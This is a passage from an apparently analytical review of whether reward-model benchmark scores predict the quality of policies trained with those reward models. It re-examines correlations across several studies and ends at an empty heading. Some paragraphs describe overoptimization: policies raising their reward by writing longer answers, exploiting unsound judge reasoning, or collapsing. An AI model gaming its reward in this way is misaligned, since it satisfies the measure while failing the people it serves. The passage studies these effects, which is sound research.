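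RewardBench 2 does not control for style, so its own correlations show how well accuracy predicts policy quality in general. Only the RM-Bench scores in the appendix are relevant to style-controlled comparisons.

### Best-of-16 sampling with 113 reward models

The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate example answers but not yet given preference training. It generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests: GSM8K and MATH for math, HumanEval+ for code, Big-Bench Hard for reasoning, PopQA for facts, IFEval for precise instructions and AlpacaEval 2 for chat. Each of the 113 reward models then rated the answers. A reward model's best-of-16 score was the average quality of the answer it rated highest for each prompt.

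These scores correlate with RewardBench 2 at 0.87. If the 113 reward models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.82 to 0.91, far narrower than is possible with four reward models. The relationship is clearly strong even though the models are probably not independent, since the team trained 120 reward models by varying a few starting models, datasets and training settings.

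The factuality domain predicted the best-of-16 average better than any other domain. The math domain predicted results on math and code well. Focus and Ties were weaker predictors, perhaps because none of the seven tests requires the skills they measure.

The choice of policy limits how far these results apply. Malik and colleagues also tried Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and the finished version of Tulu 3 8B, but dropped all three because they did too well on the tests. If 15 of a policy's 16 answers to a question are right, a random pick is right 94% of the time, so a perfect reward model can add only 6 points, compared with 50 if 8 are right. With the stronger policies, results on the seven tests also stopped correlating with one another, which suggests that little of the variation came from the reward models.

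So the 0.87 correlation applies when a policy often gets the same question right on some attempts and wrong on others. A developer with a strong policy and easy questions would gain little from a better reward model, however well it scores on the benchmark. Harder questions would presumably bring back the mix of right and wrong answers, but we can't tell from these seven tests whether the correlation would return too.

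### PPO with 17 reward models

For PPO, Malik and colleagues again started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and averaged each trained policy's scores over nine tests. The starting policy averages 54.1. The same model trained with DPO, on preference data they also used for many of their reward models, averages 60.3.

The 17 reward models fall into four groups. Nine are decent models matched to the policy, meaning they started from the Tulu 3 8B line and were trained on preferences on the prompts used for PPO. The researchers made three more matched models bad on purpose by flipping preferences in their training data. Three others started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The last two started from Tulu but were trained only on the Skywork team's preference data, which has different prompts.

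| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench average | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched, decent | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 65.9–69.1 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Matched, bad on purpose | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 33.1–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Mismatched: Llama start | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 70.1–71.2 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Mismatched: Skywork data only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 66.1–67.3 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

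The nine decent matched reward models differ by almost 19 points on RewardBench 2, yet their policies all score about 60. Ivison and colleagues had similarly found that large gains in the reward model hardly improved the policy with Tulu 2. Later theoretical work offers reasons for such a plateau. A practical reason may be that Malik and colleagues report each policy's best intermediate checkpoint, chosen across a variety of settings. A policy that improved and then got worse through overoptimization would keep its better score, which could hide differences between reward models.

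The three reward models that started from Llama have the highest scores on both RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, and they give the best results in best-of-16 sampling. But they barely improve the policy in PPO. The one with the highest RewardBench 2 score raised the policy's score from 54.1 to 54.5.

Some of the reward models differ only in their starting point, which makes the effect of lineage easier to isolate. One Tulu-based and two Llama-based reward models were trained for one pass over both preference datasets, with the same settings. Starting from Llama instead of Tulu raised the RM-Bench average and the best-of-16 score by about 2 to 3 points each, but lowered the PPO score by 5 to 6.

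Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting policy, and the gap remained. They don't establish its cause. In a separate experiment, they found that reward models score text slightly higher when it was written by their starting model or a related one, but this bias would not obviously hurt PPO, where every answer comes from the same policy.

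The mismatch was also fairly mild. The policy and the Llama-based reward models were all trained from the Llama 3.1 8B base model and differ only in their later training. The researchers used only reward models with the same tokenizer as the policy, because mixing tokenizers complicates PPO. A reward model from an unrelated family could do better or worse.

### RM-Bench against the same policies

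The appendix lists every reward model's scores on RM-Bench and the first RewardBench next to its results in best-of-n sampling and PPO. The paper gives no correlations between these scores and the results, so the Pearson correlations below are new calculations from that appendix.

| Benchmark and use | All 17 | Without the 3 bad ones | The 9 decent matched ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, best-of-16 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
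| RewardBench, best-of-16 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| RewardBench 2, best-of-16 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| RM-Bench, PPO | 0.85 | −0.72 | −0.32 |
| RewardBench, PPO | 0.81 | −0.81 | −0.10 |
| RewardBench 2, PPO | 0.72 | −0.72 | −0.26 |

With all 17 reward models included, every benchmark seems to predict both best-of-16 and PPO results. Without the three bad reward models, every benchmark still correlates positively with best-of-16 results but negatively with PPO results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and the quality of trained policies among top reward models.

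A developer who picked the reward model with the highest RM-Bench average of the 17 would do very well with best-of-16 sampling, where it scores 55.7 and only one other scores higher. But with PPO, the resulting policy scores 55.8, more than 4 points below the score expected from any of the nine decent matched reward models. The best PPO policy scored 60.7 and came from the reward model with the lowest RM-Bench average and the lowest RewardBench score of the 14 usable ones.

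If the developer knows to use only matched reward models, choosing among them by RM-Bench does less harm but still doesn't help much. The matched reward model with the highest RM-Bench average produces a policy that scores 59.8, while the mean for the nine is 60.1.

### How three bad reward models produce a high correlation

Pearson's coefficient compares the points' scatter around a line with their overall spread. Adding points far out along the line increases the spread much more than the scatter, so the coefficient rises even if the line doesn't help tell the other points apart.

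The worst of the 17 reward models has an RM-Bench average of 33.1, well below chance. PPO with this reward model lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0. This model alone accounts for about 86% of the covariance between the RM-Bench average and the PPO results, and leaving it out reduces the correlation from 0.85 to 0.35. Spearman's coefficient, which depends only on rank, is 0.07 for PPO with all 17 models. For best-of-16 sampling it is 0.84.

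Researchers ran into this problem earlier with automatic scores for machine translation. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, examined how well such scores agree with human ratings of translation systems. One score, YiSi-2, correlated with human ratings at 0.92 over 22 English–German systems, but at −0.01 when they removed two systems that were far worse than the others.

A correlation should therefore cover the choices people actually face, which are usually between candidates of similar quality. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) calculated correlations with human judgment using only pairs of summarization systems with similar automatic scores. For ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap, their best estimate was near zero. Developers choosing a reward model face a similar choice,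 since they would not consider one trained on flipped preferences.

The bad reward models do show that accuracy has some connection with PPO results, because a reward model that usually prefers wrong answers damages the policy. A developer could spot such a reward model from its RM-Bench score, but also from its score on the first RewardBench, where the worst one gets 21.9. It is also unclear how low an RM-Bench average should be before a developer worries, because none of the 17 reward models has an average between 56.4 and 65.9.

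### Why the correlation turns negative

A narrower range of reward models should weaken a correlation, but it doesn't explain a change of sign. If the same line and the same amount of scatter applied across the whole range, the correlation in the narrower group would be

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

where r is the correlation over the full range and u is the standard deviation of the benchmark scores in the narrower group divided by that in the full one. The RM-Bench averages have a standard deviation of 9.5 points over all 17 reward models and 1.7 over the 14 usable ones, so u is about 0.18. For PPO, r = 0.85 gives r′ = 0.27. The actual figure is −0.72. For best-of-16 sampling, r = 0.96 gives 0.52, and the actual figure is 0.81, so here RM-Bench ranks the usable reward models better than the narrower range would suggest.

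Lineage accounts for most of the reversal under PPO. The three Llama-based reward models average 70.6 on RM-Bench, and their policies average 55.6. The nine decent matched reward models average 67.3, and their policies average 60.1. A line through the two groups' averages therefore slopes downward, regardless of the trend within each group.

The nine policies in the matched cluster have such similar scores that there is almost nothing to predict. The standard deviation is 0.4 points, and the results of Ivison and colleagues suggest that repeating a PPO run can shift an average by about that much. The correlation of −0.32 has a p-value of about 0.4, so it does not show that better reward models make worse policies.

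The −0.72 also depends on which reward models the researchers happened to include. It could have been very different if they had included more mismatched reward models with low RM-Bench averages, or fewer Llama-based ones with high averages. The choice of which points to exclude matters too. Mathur and colleagues identify outliers from the human ratings alone and remove systems whose ratings are unusually far from the median. Applying the same rule to the PPO scores removes two of the bad reward models and one of the Llama-based ones, and leaves a correlation of 0.09. None of these ways of handling outliers leaves a positive correlation that would be useful to a developer.

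Malik and colleagues advise developers who plan to use PPO to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model (its data and training settings) and apply it to a model from their own policy's lineage. Downloading the reward model itself seems safe only for uses like best-of-n sampling. Their data support this limit on downloading well, but the advice to copy the recipe is less certain, because a better recipe made little difference among the nine matched reward models.

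### Does RM-Bench beat RewardBench?

Across all 17 reward models, scores on RM-Bench and RewardBench correlate at 0.98, so the two benchmarks could hardly differ in what they predict. Much of that agreement again comes from the three bad reward models, which score very poorly on both. Among the other 14, the correlation is 0.69, so one benchmark could be a better predictor than the other.

For best-of-16 sampling, RM-Bench looks better than RewardBench across the 14 reward models, with a correlation of 0.81 compared with 0.43. Williams's test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference if we treat the reward models as independent. This is stronger evidence for RM-Bench than the original study provided.

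But the whole advantage comes from the two reward models trained only on the Skywork data. They score 88.3 and 87.1 on RewardBench, close to the best of the 17, but 67.3 and 66.1 on RM-Bench, in the lower half of the usable group. Their best-of-16 scores are poor, at 50.0 and 49.2. Without these two models, the correlations are 0.79 for RM-Bench and 0.80 for RewardBench.

RM-Bench ranked these two correctly and RewardBench did not, but this evidence comes from only one dataset. Malik and colleagues describe the Skywork data as a selection that produces very high scores on existing benchmarks. Their domain scores suggest that it is weak on factuality. The best Tulu-based reward model trained on Skywork data scores 93.7 on Focus but only 62.9 on factuality, while the best one trained on Tulu data scores 71.3 and 74.3. Factuality best predicts best-of-16 results, so a reward model with this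 profile would be expected to perform worse than its scores on existing benchmarks suggest.

RewardBench also has flaws that may help a reward model score well without judging content. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that in its math pairs, the correct answers put the result in a LaTeX box, while the wrong ones put it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model that scores boxed results higher could therefore pick the correct answers without checking the math. RM-Bench's normal and hard comparisons remove that sort of shortcut, which might be why the two Skywork-trained models did less well on it, but the data aren't enough to confirm this.

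RM-Bench also has a higher best-of-16 correlation than RewardBench 2 among the 14, but that comparison is less fair because three of the seven tests in the best-of-16 score (MATH, AlpacaEval 2 and HumanEval+) share prompts with RM-Bench or come from the same sources. RewardBench 2 was designed to avoid such overlap. RM-Bench builds on prompts from the first RewardBench, so the comparison between those two doesn't have this problem.

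For PPO, RM-Bench has no useful advantage over RewardBench. Its correlation among the 14 is −0.72 and RewardBench's is −0.81, so a developer would do badly by following either benchmark.

### Other teams' experience with reinforcement learning

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) had already reported, based on repeated experiments, that a higher score on reward model benchmarks did not necessarily mean a better policy after reinforcement learning. It gives no correlation between the two.

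*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with reward models of several sizes. Higher RewardBench scores did not reliably lead to better results on ArenaHard. Reward model size was a better predictor, and the largest reward model, with 72 billion parameters, led to the best style-controlled ArenaHard score. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers, while answer length was much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter one. The larger reward model also led to about 3% higher accuracy on AIME 2025, a math competition, but on code the choice of reward model changed results by less than 1%.

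Hard accuracy should detect this kind of failure in advance, but *Nemotron-Cascade* compares the policies with RewardBench scores, so it can't show whether RM-Bench would have detected this one.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) used RewardBench 2 data to test judges that write out their reasoning before choosing between two answers. They split each set of four answers into three pairs and left out the Ties subset. On these pairs, Qwen3-14B was right 87.9% of the time and RRM-32B, a specialized judge, 88.5%. They then used each judge to train the same Qwen3-8B policy with reinforcement learning. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

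Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to how sound the judges' reasons were. They had Gemini-3-Pro compare each judge's explanation with a reference explanation, and found that 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts on RewardBench 2 rested on unsound reasons, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. An example of an unsound reason was praising bullet points when the real difference was a factual error. This fits the idea that a policy exploits whatever its judge wrongly rewards. The difference may also be partly due to Qwen3-14B belonging to the same model family as the policy.

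Across all the judges Lai and colleagues used for training, accuracy on the RewardBench 2 pairs has a correlation of only 0.38 with policy quality, while the share of verdicts that were both correct and soundly explained has a correlation of 0.92. There seem to be only seven judges, and this time the extreme result, a policy that collapsed, lowers the correlation for accuracy instead of raising it. For the other six policies, which Lai and colleagues list, the correlation works out at 0.66 for accuracy and 0.81 for soundly explained verdicts. So accuracy may have been a reasonable guide to most of these judges, but it failed to predict the collapse.

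### The missing hard accuracy

The appendix to *RewardBench 2* gives each reward model's average RM-Bench accuracy, without separate figures for easy, normal and hard comparisons. This is the main gap in the evidence, because the theory behind RM-Bench is about the hard comparisons.

Reward models with the same average can differ considerably in hard accuracy. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports two reward models that both average 79.9 but have hard accuracies of 63.5 and 72.2. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) finds that reward models that score several qualities separately tend to have low RM-Bench averages because their easy and normal accuracy is weak, while their hard accuracy is comparatively better.

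So hard accuracy might still rank the 14 usable reward models correctly where the average fails. It would have to do so despite a large effect of lineage, and for the nine matched models it would have to predict differences that may be mostly noise. Malik and colleagues have already run the 17 reward models on RM-Bench, so they would only need to publish the breakdown for this to be checked.

Studies that do report hard accuracy alongside policy results compare very few reward models. The main comparison in *RLBFF*, by a team at NVIDIA, has two. One is an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. The other is given a principle, such as "accuracy of information", and generates reasoning about whether the answer satisfies it. Its score is based on the probability it then assigns to the answer satisfying the principle. The team trained both on similar data and used each to train Qwen3-32B with GRPO,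 a method related to PPO that compares each answer's reward with the rewards of several other answers to the same prompt.

| | Easy | Normal | Hard | Arena Hard v2 | WildBench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | – | – | – | 44.0 | 67.6 | 9.38 |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 89.2 | 82.0 | 64.2 | 47.5 | 67.4 | 9.45 |
| Principle-based reward model | 88.9 | 86.4 | 83.4 | 55.6 | 70.3 | 9.50 |

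The last three columns are chat tests in which a language model judges the policy's answers. The reward model with the higher hard accuracy led to the better policy on all three, and the 8.1-point gap on Arena Hard v2 is far outside the margins of error of about 1.6 points. The two reward models have almost the same easy accuracy, and their difference in hard accuracy accounts for over 80% of the difference between their RM-Bench averages. On its face, this is what Liu, Yao and colleagues would predict.

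But the reward models differ in several other ways that could explain the result. Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, the principle-based one reasons at length before it scores an answer and receives a principle chosen for each training prompt. It also started from Qwen3-32B, the same model as the policy, while the team's scalar reward models, including the Bradley-Terry one, started from Llama 3.3 70B. In experiments by Malik and colleagues, this kind of mismatch lowered a policy's score by 5 points or more, even when the mismatched reward model had the higher benchmark score.

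## Other benchmark studies that checked their scores against policies

In the three main studies of this kind, teams tested whether their own benchmarks predict policy quality. None of the studies includes RM-Bench in its comparisons, so they don't directly show how well style-controlled accuracy predicts policy quality. They do help in judging how much weight to give a correlation like RM-Bench's 0.55, because in each study the team that built the benchmark also chose the outcome it was meant to predict. One study uses human votes, so it can be used to check whether people's preference for style puts a style-neutral reward model at a disadvantage.

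*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, the site where visitors compare anonymous chatbots, and 2,555 questions with checkable answers. For *RMB* (2024), Zhou, Zheng and colleagues collected over 18,000 pairs of answers to real users' prompts and had GPT-4 judge their quality. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reward model picks the answer that suits a particular user. *ToolRM* (2025) uses FC-RewardBench, a benchmark for tool calling, in which a model writes commands for other software.

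| Study | Reward models | Policies | Outcome | Correlation | Was style controlled in the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Yao and colleagues (RM-Bench) | 4 | PPO | Math, code and safety tests | 0.55 | Mostly not needed |
| Frick and colleagues (PPE) | 9 | DPO | Human votes | 0.77 | Only in a second analysis |
| Zhou and colleagues (RMB) | 8 | Best-of-5 | Helpfulness and safety tests | Positive, shown in charts | No control reported |
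| Malik and colleagues (RewardBench 2) | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven tests | 0.87 | Mostly not needed |
| *ToolRM* (FC-RewardBench) | 11 | Best-of-32 | Five tool-calling tests | 0.84 | Not needed |
| Ma and colleagues (Personalized RewardBench) | 6 | Best-of-16 | Judge's score for meeting a user's needs | 0.26 | No |
| Ma and colleagues (Personalized RewardBench) | 6 | PPO | Judge's score for meeting a user's needs | 0.37 | No |

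The coefficients for RMB and Personalized RewardBench are Spearman's, and the others are Pearson's. Style control is "not needed" where a test has checkable answers, because a wrong answer gets no credit for good formatting.

### Human votes after DPO

Frick and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and had it write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models scored all the answers. For each prompt, a reward model's top-scoring answer became the preferred one and an answer from a random rank became the rejected one. The researchers then used DPO to train a separate policy on each reward model's pairs.

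This method falls between best-of-n sampling and PPO. Training changes the policy, but the reward model scores only answers from the starting policy. The policy therefore has less opportunity than under PPO to find new kinds of answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the nine policies and three unmodified Llama models, without knowing which was which. The policies' scores range from 1172 to 1216, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The starting policy scored 1178. Five reward models raised that score, and four left it about the same. Those four include Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the 2024 leader on RM-Bench, whose policy scored 1176.

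The best predictor of these scores was simple accuracy on PPE's human votes, meaning how often the reward model preferred the answer the voter chose. The reported correlation is 0.77. The researchers also used each reward model to rank 20 chatbots, but how closely its ranking matched the voters' ranking had almost no correlation with these scores. A reward model can apparently rank chatbots well and still make too many mistakes on single comparisons, which are what DPO learns from. Among the questions with checkable answers, the math questions were the best predictor.

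The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers judged each reward model by its weakest categories instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit a reward model's weakness in any domain. The case for hard accuracy uses a similar argument, although PPE's categories are types of prompts, such as coding or math, and not styles of answers.

The negative correlation for RewardBench mentioned earlier comes from this experiment. But Frick and colleagues had picked the nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores. This narrows the range of scores on RewardBench much more than on PPE, which tends to weaken RewardBench's correlation. The result shows that RewardBench didn't help in choosing among models that scored high on it, but the comparison with PPE is unfair to RewardBench.

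PPE's own correlation of 0.77 is also uncertain. With nine reward models, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.95. Because the study compares more than 70 combinations of metric and prompt category, the strongest correlation would probably be weaker if the experiment were repeated.

The correlation between overall accuracy on the human votes and the policies' scores is 0.71, calculated from the published tables. Most of it comes from a single family of reward models. Without Athene-RM-70B and Athene-RM-8B, which have the highest accuracy and produced the two best policies, the correlation falls to 0.28. Four of the paper's authors also worked on Athene, but the voting was blind, so this is no reason to doubt the Athene policies' scores.

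### Best-of-n sampling and the format of the benchmark

Zhou and colleagues had each reward model choose the best of five answers, which came from a single policy in some runs and from five different models in others. They measured the quality of the chosen answers on MixEval-Hard (questions with known answers), Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) and AdvBench (harmful requests). The ranking of reward models on their benchmark, RMB, correlated positively with these results, while RewardBench's ranking correlated poorly. They did not run PPO, which they considered too slow and unstable.

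RMB has two scoring methods. Pairwise scoring is the usual accuracy on pairs. Best-of-n scoring gives credit only if the reward model scores the best answer above each of two or more worse ones. Zhou and colleagues report that best-of-n scoring generally predicted the outcomes better, and suggest that it may be the better way to evaluate reward models.

RMB's published scores suggest that any advantage of best-of-n scoring is small. The test covered only scalar reward models, which output a number instead of a written judgment, and RMB's main table lists eight of these. On both helpfulness and harmlessness, the two scoring methods rank the eight in the same order except for one swap between neighbors. On helpfulness, the swapped models' scores differ by only 0.001. With eight models, one such swap can change Spearman's coefficient by at most 0.17, and by only 0.02 if the two models' policies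 are also neighbors in quality. Best-of-n scoring spreads the scores out more, but if these were the eight models in the test, it hardly changes which reward model a developer would choose.

FC-RewardBench has a higher correlation, averaging 0.84 across six policies and five tests. The averages for individual policies range from 0.62 to 0.94. Three of the 11 reward models are *ToolRM*'s own, built for tool calling, and the other eight come from the RewardBench leaderboard. If *ToolRM*'s three models lead on both the benchmark and the tests, much of the correlation may come from the gap between them and the other eight. The three deliberately bad reward models in the RewardBench 2 data had a similar effect.

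The choice of reward models can unintentionally favor a benchmark. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a best-of-16 test with 20 reward models, selected for their varied performance on its benchmark. Selecting models this way widens the range of scores and usually raises the correlation. The selection for PPE instead narrowed the range of scores on its rival benchmark. Neither choice is unreasonable, but the difference makes the coefficients in the table hard to compare.

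### Weak correlations for personal preferences

Ma and colleagues used the same six reward models for best-of-16 sampling and for PPO, with a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. A larger model judged the answers against a list of what each user wanted. Scores on Personalized RewardBench had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with the best-of-16 results and 0.37 with the PPO results. Two other sets of personalized preferences had lower correlations, 0.09 each for best-of-16 and 0.03 and 0.14 for PPO.

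The paper's claim that benchmark accuracy is a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model steers a policy is much too strong, because it rests on only six reward models. If a benchmark ranked six reward models at random, its correlation with the outcome would be at least 0.37, positive or negative, about half the time. The correlation would need to reach 0.89 to pass the usual 5% threshold. The paper defends its rankings with confidence intervals of about 3 points either way for each reward model's accuracy, based on roughly 1,000 pairs per topic. These intervals show how precisely each accuracy was measured, but they don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only six reward models.

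They also report a score of over 0.9 on a measure that gives most weight to the top of the ranking. The score is high mostly because one reward model, InternLM2-7B, came first on the benchmark and in both outcomes. A developer relying on the benchmark would have been right to choose that model, but would also have rejected InternLM2-1.8B, which produced the second-best results with both methods despite having the lowest accuracy of the six, about 54%.

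The standard Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which has a hard accuracy of 86.5 on RM-Bench, came fifth with best-of-16 and fourth with PPO. This is only weak evidence against RM-Bench, because an accurate answer can still miss what a particular user wanted. Ma and colleagues did not test RM-Bench as a competing benchmark, though this would have required no further policy training.

The PPO results are also erratic. Training with that Skywork model raised the policy's score on lifestyle questions from 0.15 to 0.36 but lowered its score on questions about society from 0.14 to 0.02. Two of the six policies scored lower on average than the starting policy. The researchers had set the penalty for drifting from the starting policy to zero, which makes overoptimization more likely. With an ordinary penalty, the six policies might have ranked differently.

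### Outcomes that resemble the benchmark

Each new benchmark tends to predict the outcome its authors chose better than rival benchmarks do, but that outcome often resembles the benchmark's own tasks or data. PPE uses Chatbot Arena votes to predict other Chatbot Arena votes. Its policies were trained on 8,000 prompts, 7,000 of which came from the same pool of 50,000 Chatbot Arena conversations as its benchmark pairs. FC-RewardBench, a tool-calling benchmark, predicts success at tool calling. RM-Bench's best-of-n test used tasks close to its own math and code prompts.

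Ma and colleagues went furthest, testing the policies on the benchmark's own questions and judging the answers by the lists of user needs they had used to write its pairs. They argue that the indirect tests in other studies miss what matters in open-ended questions, which is a fair point for a developer who wants personalized answers. But their benchmark's lead of 0.17 in best-of-16 sampling is not impressive, because this test gives it a large advantage over rivals built from other people's questions.

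A benchmark can reasonably resemble the outcomes it is used to predict. Someone building a coding assistant, for example, should want a benchmark that predicts coding performance. But evidence that a benchmark is the better predictor of outcomes similar to its own content does not justify a paper's conclusion that it is the better predictor in general.

The PPE data provide only weak evidence that resemblance explains these results. Accuracy on human votes correlates at 0.71 with the policies' vote scores, compared with 0.60 for average accuracy on the questions with checkable answers. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is too small to mean much with nine reward models.

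The RewardBench 2 data are more informative because they separate a benchmark's similarity to the outcome from who designed the benchmark. Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 and chose the best-of-16 outcome, but RM-Bench predicted that outcome better across the 14 usable reward models, and its content overlaps with the outcome more. Overlap in content may therefore matter more than who designed the benchmark.

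Tests by other teams avoid part of this problem. The two judges that Lai and colleagues compared were also nearly equal on PPE's human votes, at 65.2% and 65.1%, so PPE accuracy did not predict that one of the two policies would collapse. This comparison covers only one pair of judges, and Frick and colleagues had cautioned that their DPO findings might not carry over to methods such as PPO, where overoptimization is a greater risk.

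A direct test would score one set of reward models on several benchmarks, then measure the policies trained with them on an outcome resembling each benchmark. If resemblance is the explanation, each benchmark's scores would correlate most strongly with the outcome that resembles it. For RM-Bench, results on tasks unrelated to its prompts would be the most useful. The cost of training policies makes such a study unlikely, and some newer benchmarks include no policy test. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) scored 24 reward models but left to future work the question of whether high scores lead to better policies.

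### Do human votes penalize style-neutral reward models?

RM-Bench treats style as a distraction from correctness, but voters may prefer long, well-formatted answers. If they do, a reward model that ignores style could train a plainer policy, which voters might rate lower even if its answers were more accurate. A weak correlation between hard accuracy and human votes would then partly reflect the voters' tastes. The Tulu 2.5 results hint at this, since the policy trained with the reward model that had the lowest hard accuracy on chat scored highest on instruction following.

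Voters on Chatbot Arena tend to choose longer answers. A rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with 59.8% of PPE's votes. Three of the nine reward models used for training did worse than this rule, including Nemotron-4-340B-Reward at 59.3%.

Frick and colleagues also calculated style-controlled scores for their policies by adding length and Markdown to the statistical model that turns votes into scores. The ranking hardly changed, although it should have changed noticeably if voters had penalized style-neutral reward models. Each trained policy lost between 2 and 7 points, the gap between the best and worst shrank from 44 points to 39, and the two sets of scores correlate at above 0.99. Their correlation with reward model accuracy on human votes fell slightly, from 0.71 to 0.66, while the correlation with accuracy on checkable answers stayed about the same, at 0.60 and 0.58.

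PPE also reports accuracy on the votes in which the shorter answer won. This is the study's closest measure to hard accuracy, because a reward model that favors length will get these pairs wrong. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward had the highest accuracy on them, 62.7%, but its policy scored lowest of the nine. InternLM2-7B had the lowest accuracy, 45.8%, and its policy came third.

Across all nine reward models, this accuracy has a correlation of −0.36 with the policies' vote scores. This is weak evidence of a penalty for resisting length, because the p-value is about 0.35 and the correlation becomes +0.34 without the two reward models just mentioned. Voters' taste for style also doesn't seem to explain the negative correlation, since correcting the scores for style should then move it toward zero, but it is −0.37 after the correction.

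The results for Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B also give reason to doubt that voters impose a large penalty. Its developers trained it on data meant to counteract common biases. It agreed with voters slightly less often than always picking the longer answer would, yet the policy trained with it came fourth, 22 points above the starting policy.

So the votes in this experiment don't seem to have disadvantaged style-neutral reward models, but the experiment was a weak test. All nine policies started from the same polished chat model and trained on only 8,000 pairs, so their styles may not have differed much. PPO can change a policy's style much more, and voters might then react more strongly. A better test would train policies with reward models that have similar normal accuracy but very different hard accuracy, and compare the votes with and without style control.

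Complete neutrality toward style may not be the right goal either. The prompts in *RMGAP* ask for a particular style, such as a precise legal definition of armed robbery or a casual explanation for teenagers, and the reward model has to prefer the answer that fits. The best of the 24 reward models picked the right answer out of four only 49.3% of the time. RM-Bench can't measure this weakness because its prompts give no reason to prefer one style over another.

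## Experiments in which the true reward is known

Human voters and judge models may favor the same styles as a reward model, which makes it hard to tell whether a policy has really improved. Some researchers avoid this problem by defining the true reward in advance. In the most systematic of these experiments, reward model accuracy correlated with the policy's real gain at 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.64 for PPO. Only one study, on math, tested RM-Bench's format, and accuracy in that format predicted results less well than accuracy on answers from many different models.

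Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the basic design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They chose one reward model as the gold reward and had it label pairs of answers in place of human annotators. They trained other reward models, called proxies, on those labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies and used the gold reward to measure the real gain. The gold model is usually much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this difference in size imitates the gap between human preferences and what a network of limited size can learn.

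In such experiments, the proxy's score almost always keeps rising, while the gold reward rises at first and then often falls. This is called overoptimization, and these experiments can measure it directly. But if the gold model gives longer answers higher scores, length counts as quality in the experiment.

### Ten reward models that take turns as the gold reward

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same mixture of eight public preference datasets, randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each model. The reward models and the policy all started from Llama 3 8B Instruct. The researchers optimized the policy against each reward model once with best-of-1280 sampling and once with PPO.

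Each reward model took a turn as the gold reward while the other nine acted as proxies, which gives 90 gold-proxy pairs. A proxy's accuracy was the share of RewardBench pairs on which it agreed with the gold model. To measure how much of the possible improvement the policy achieved, the researchers defined the normalized drop ratio:

$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

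J is a policy's average gold reward, and π₀ is the starting policy. The other two policies are optimized with the same settings, one against the proxy and one against the gold reward. Suppose the starting policy scores 2, the gold-optimized policy 6 and the proxy-optimized policy 5. The ratio is then (5 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 3/4, so optimizing against the proxy lost a quarter of the possible gain. A negative ratio means that optimizing against the proxy made the policy worse than it was at the start.

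The Pearson correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.752 for best-of-n and 0.640 for PPO. However, the most accurate proxy often did not produce the best policy. The mean reciprocal rank of its policy among the nine (1 for first place, 1/2 for second, and so on) was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, compared with 0.31 for choosing a proxy at random. The paper's charts also show that proxies of similar accuracy led to policies with quite different gains.

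Wen and colleagues call the correlation weak, which seems too harsh for 0.752, but the conditions made a high correlation more likely. The reward models and policy had the same lineage, and the same prompts were used to measure accuracy and to optimize. Label flips can also create large differences in quality, which tend to raise a correlation. For best-of-n, the correlation was much lower when the researchers varied the amount of training data than when they varied the size of the reward model. The 90 pairs are also far from independent observations, because they reuse ten reward models.

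The PPO result is less stable than the best-of-n result. In their main experiment, Wen and colleagues ran PPO without a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, and Spearman's coefficient was 0.61. They then repeated the comparison with the same reward models and several penalty sizes. The coefficient was 0.48 with no penalty, 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05 and 0.63 with 0.10. Because the two comparisons without a penalty gave such different coefficients, differences of about 0.1 between PPO settings may be noise.

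### Which comparisons predict best

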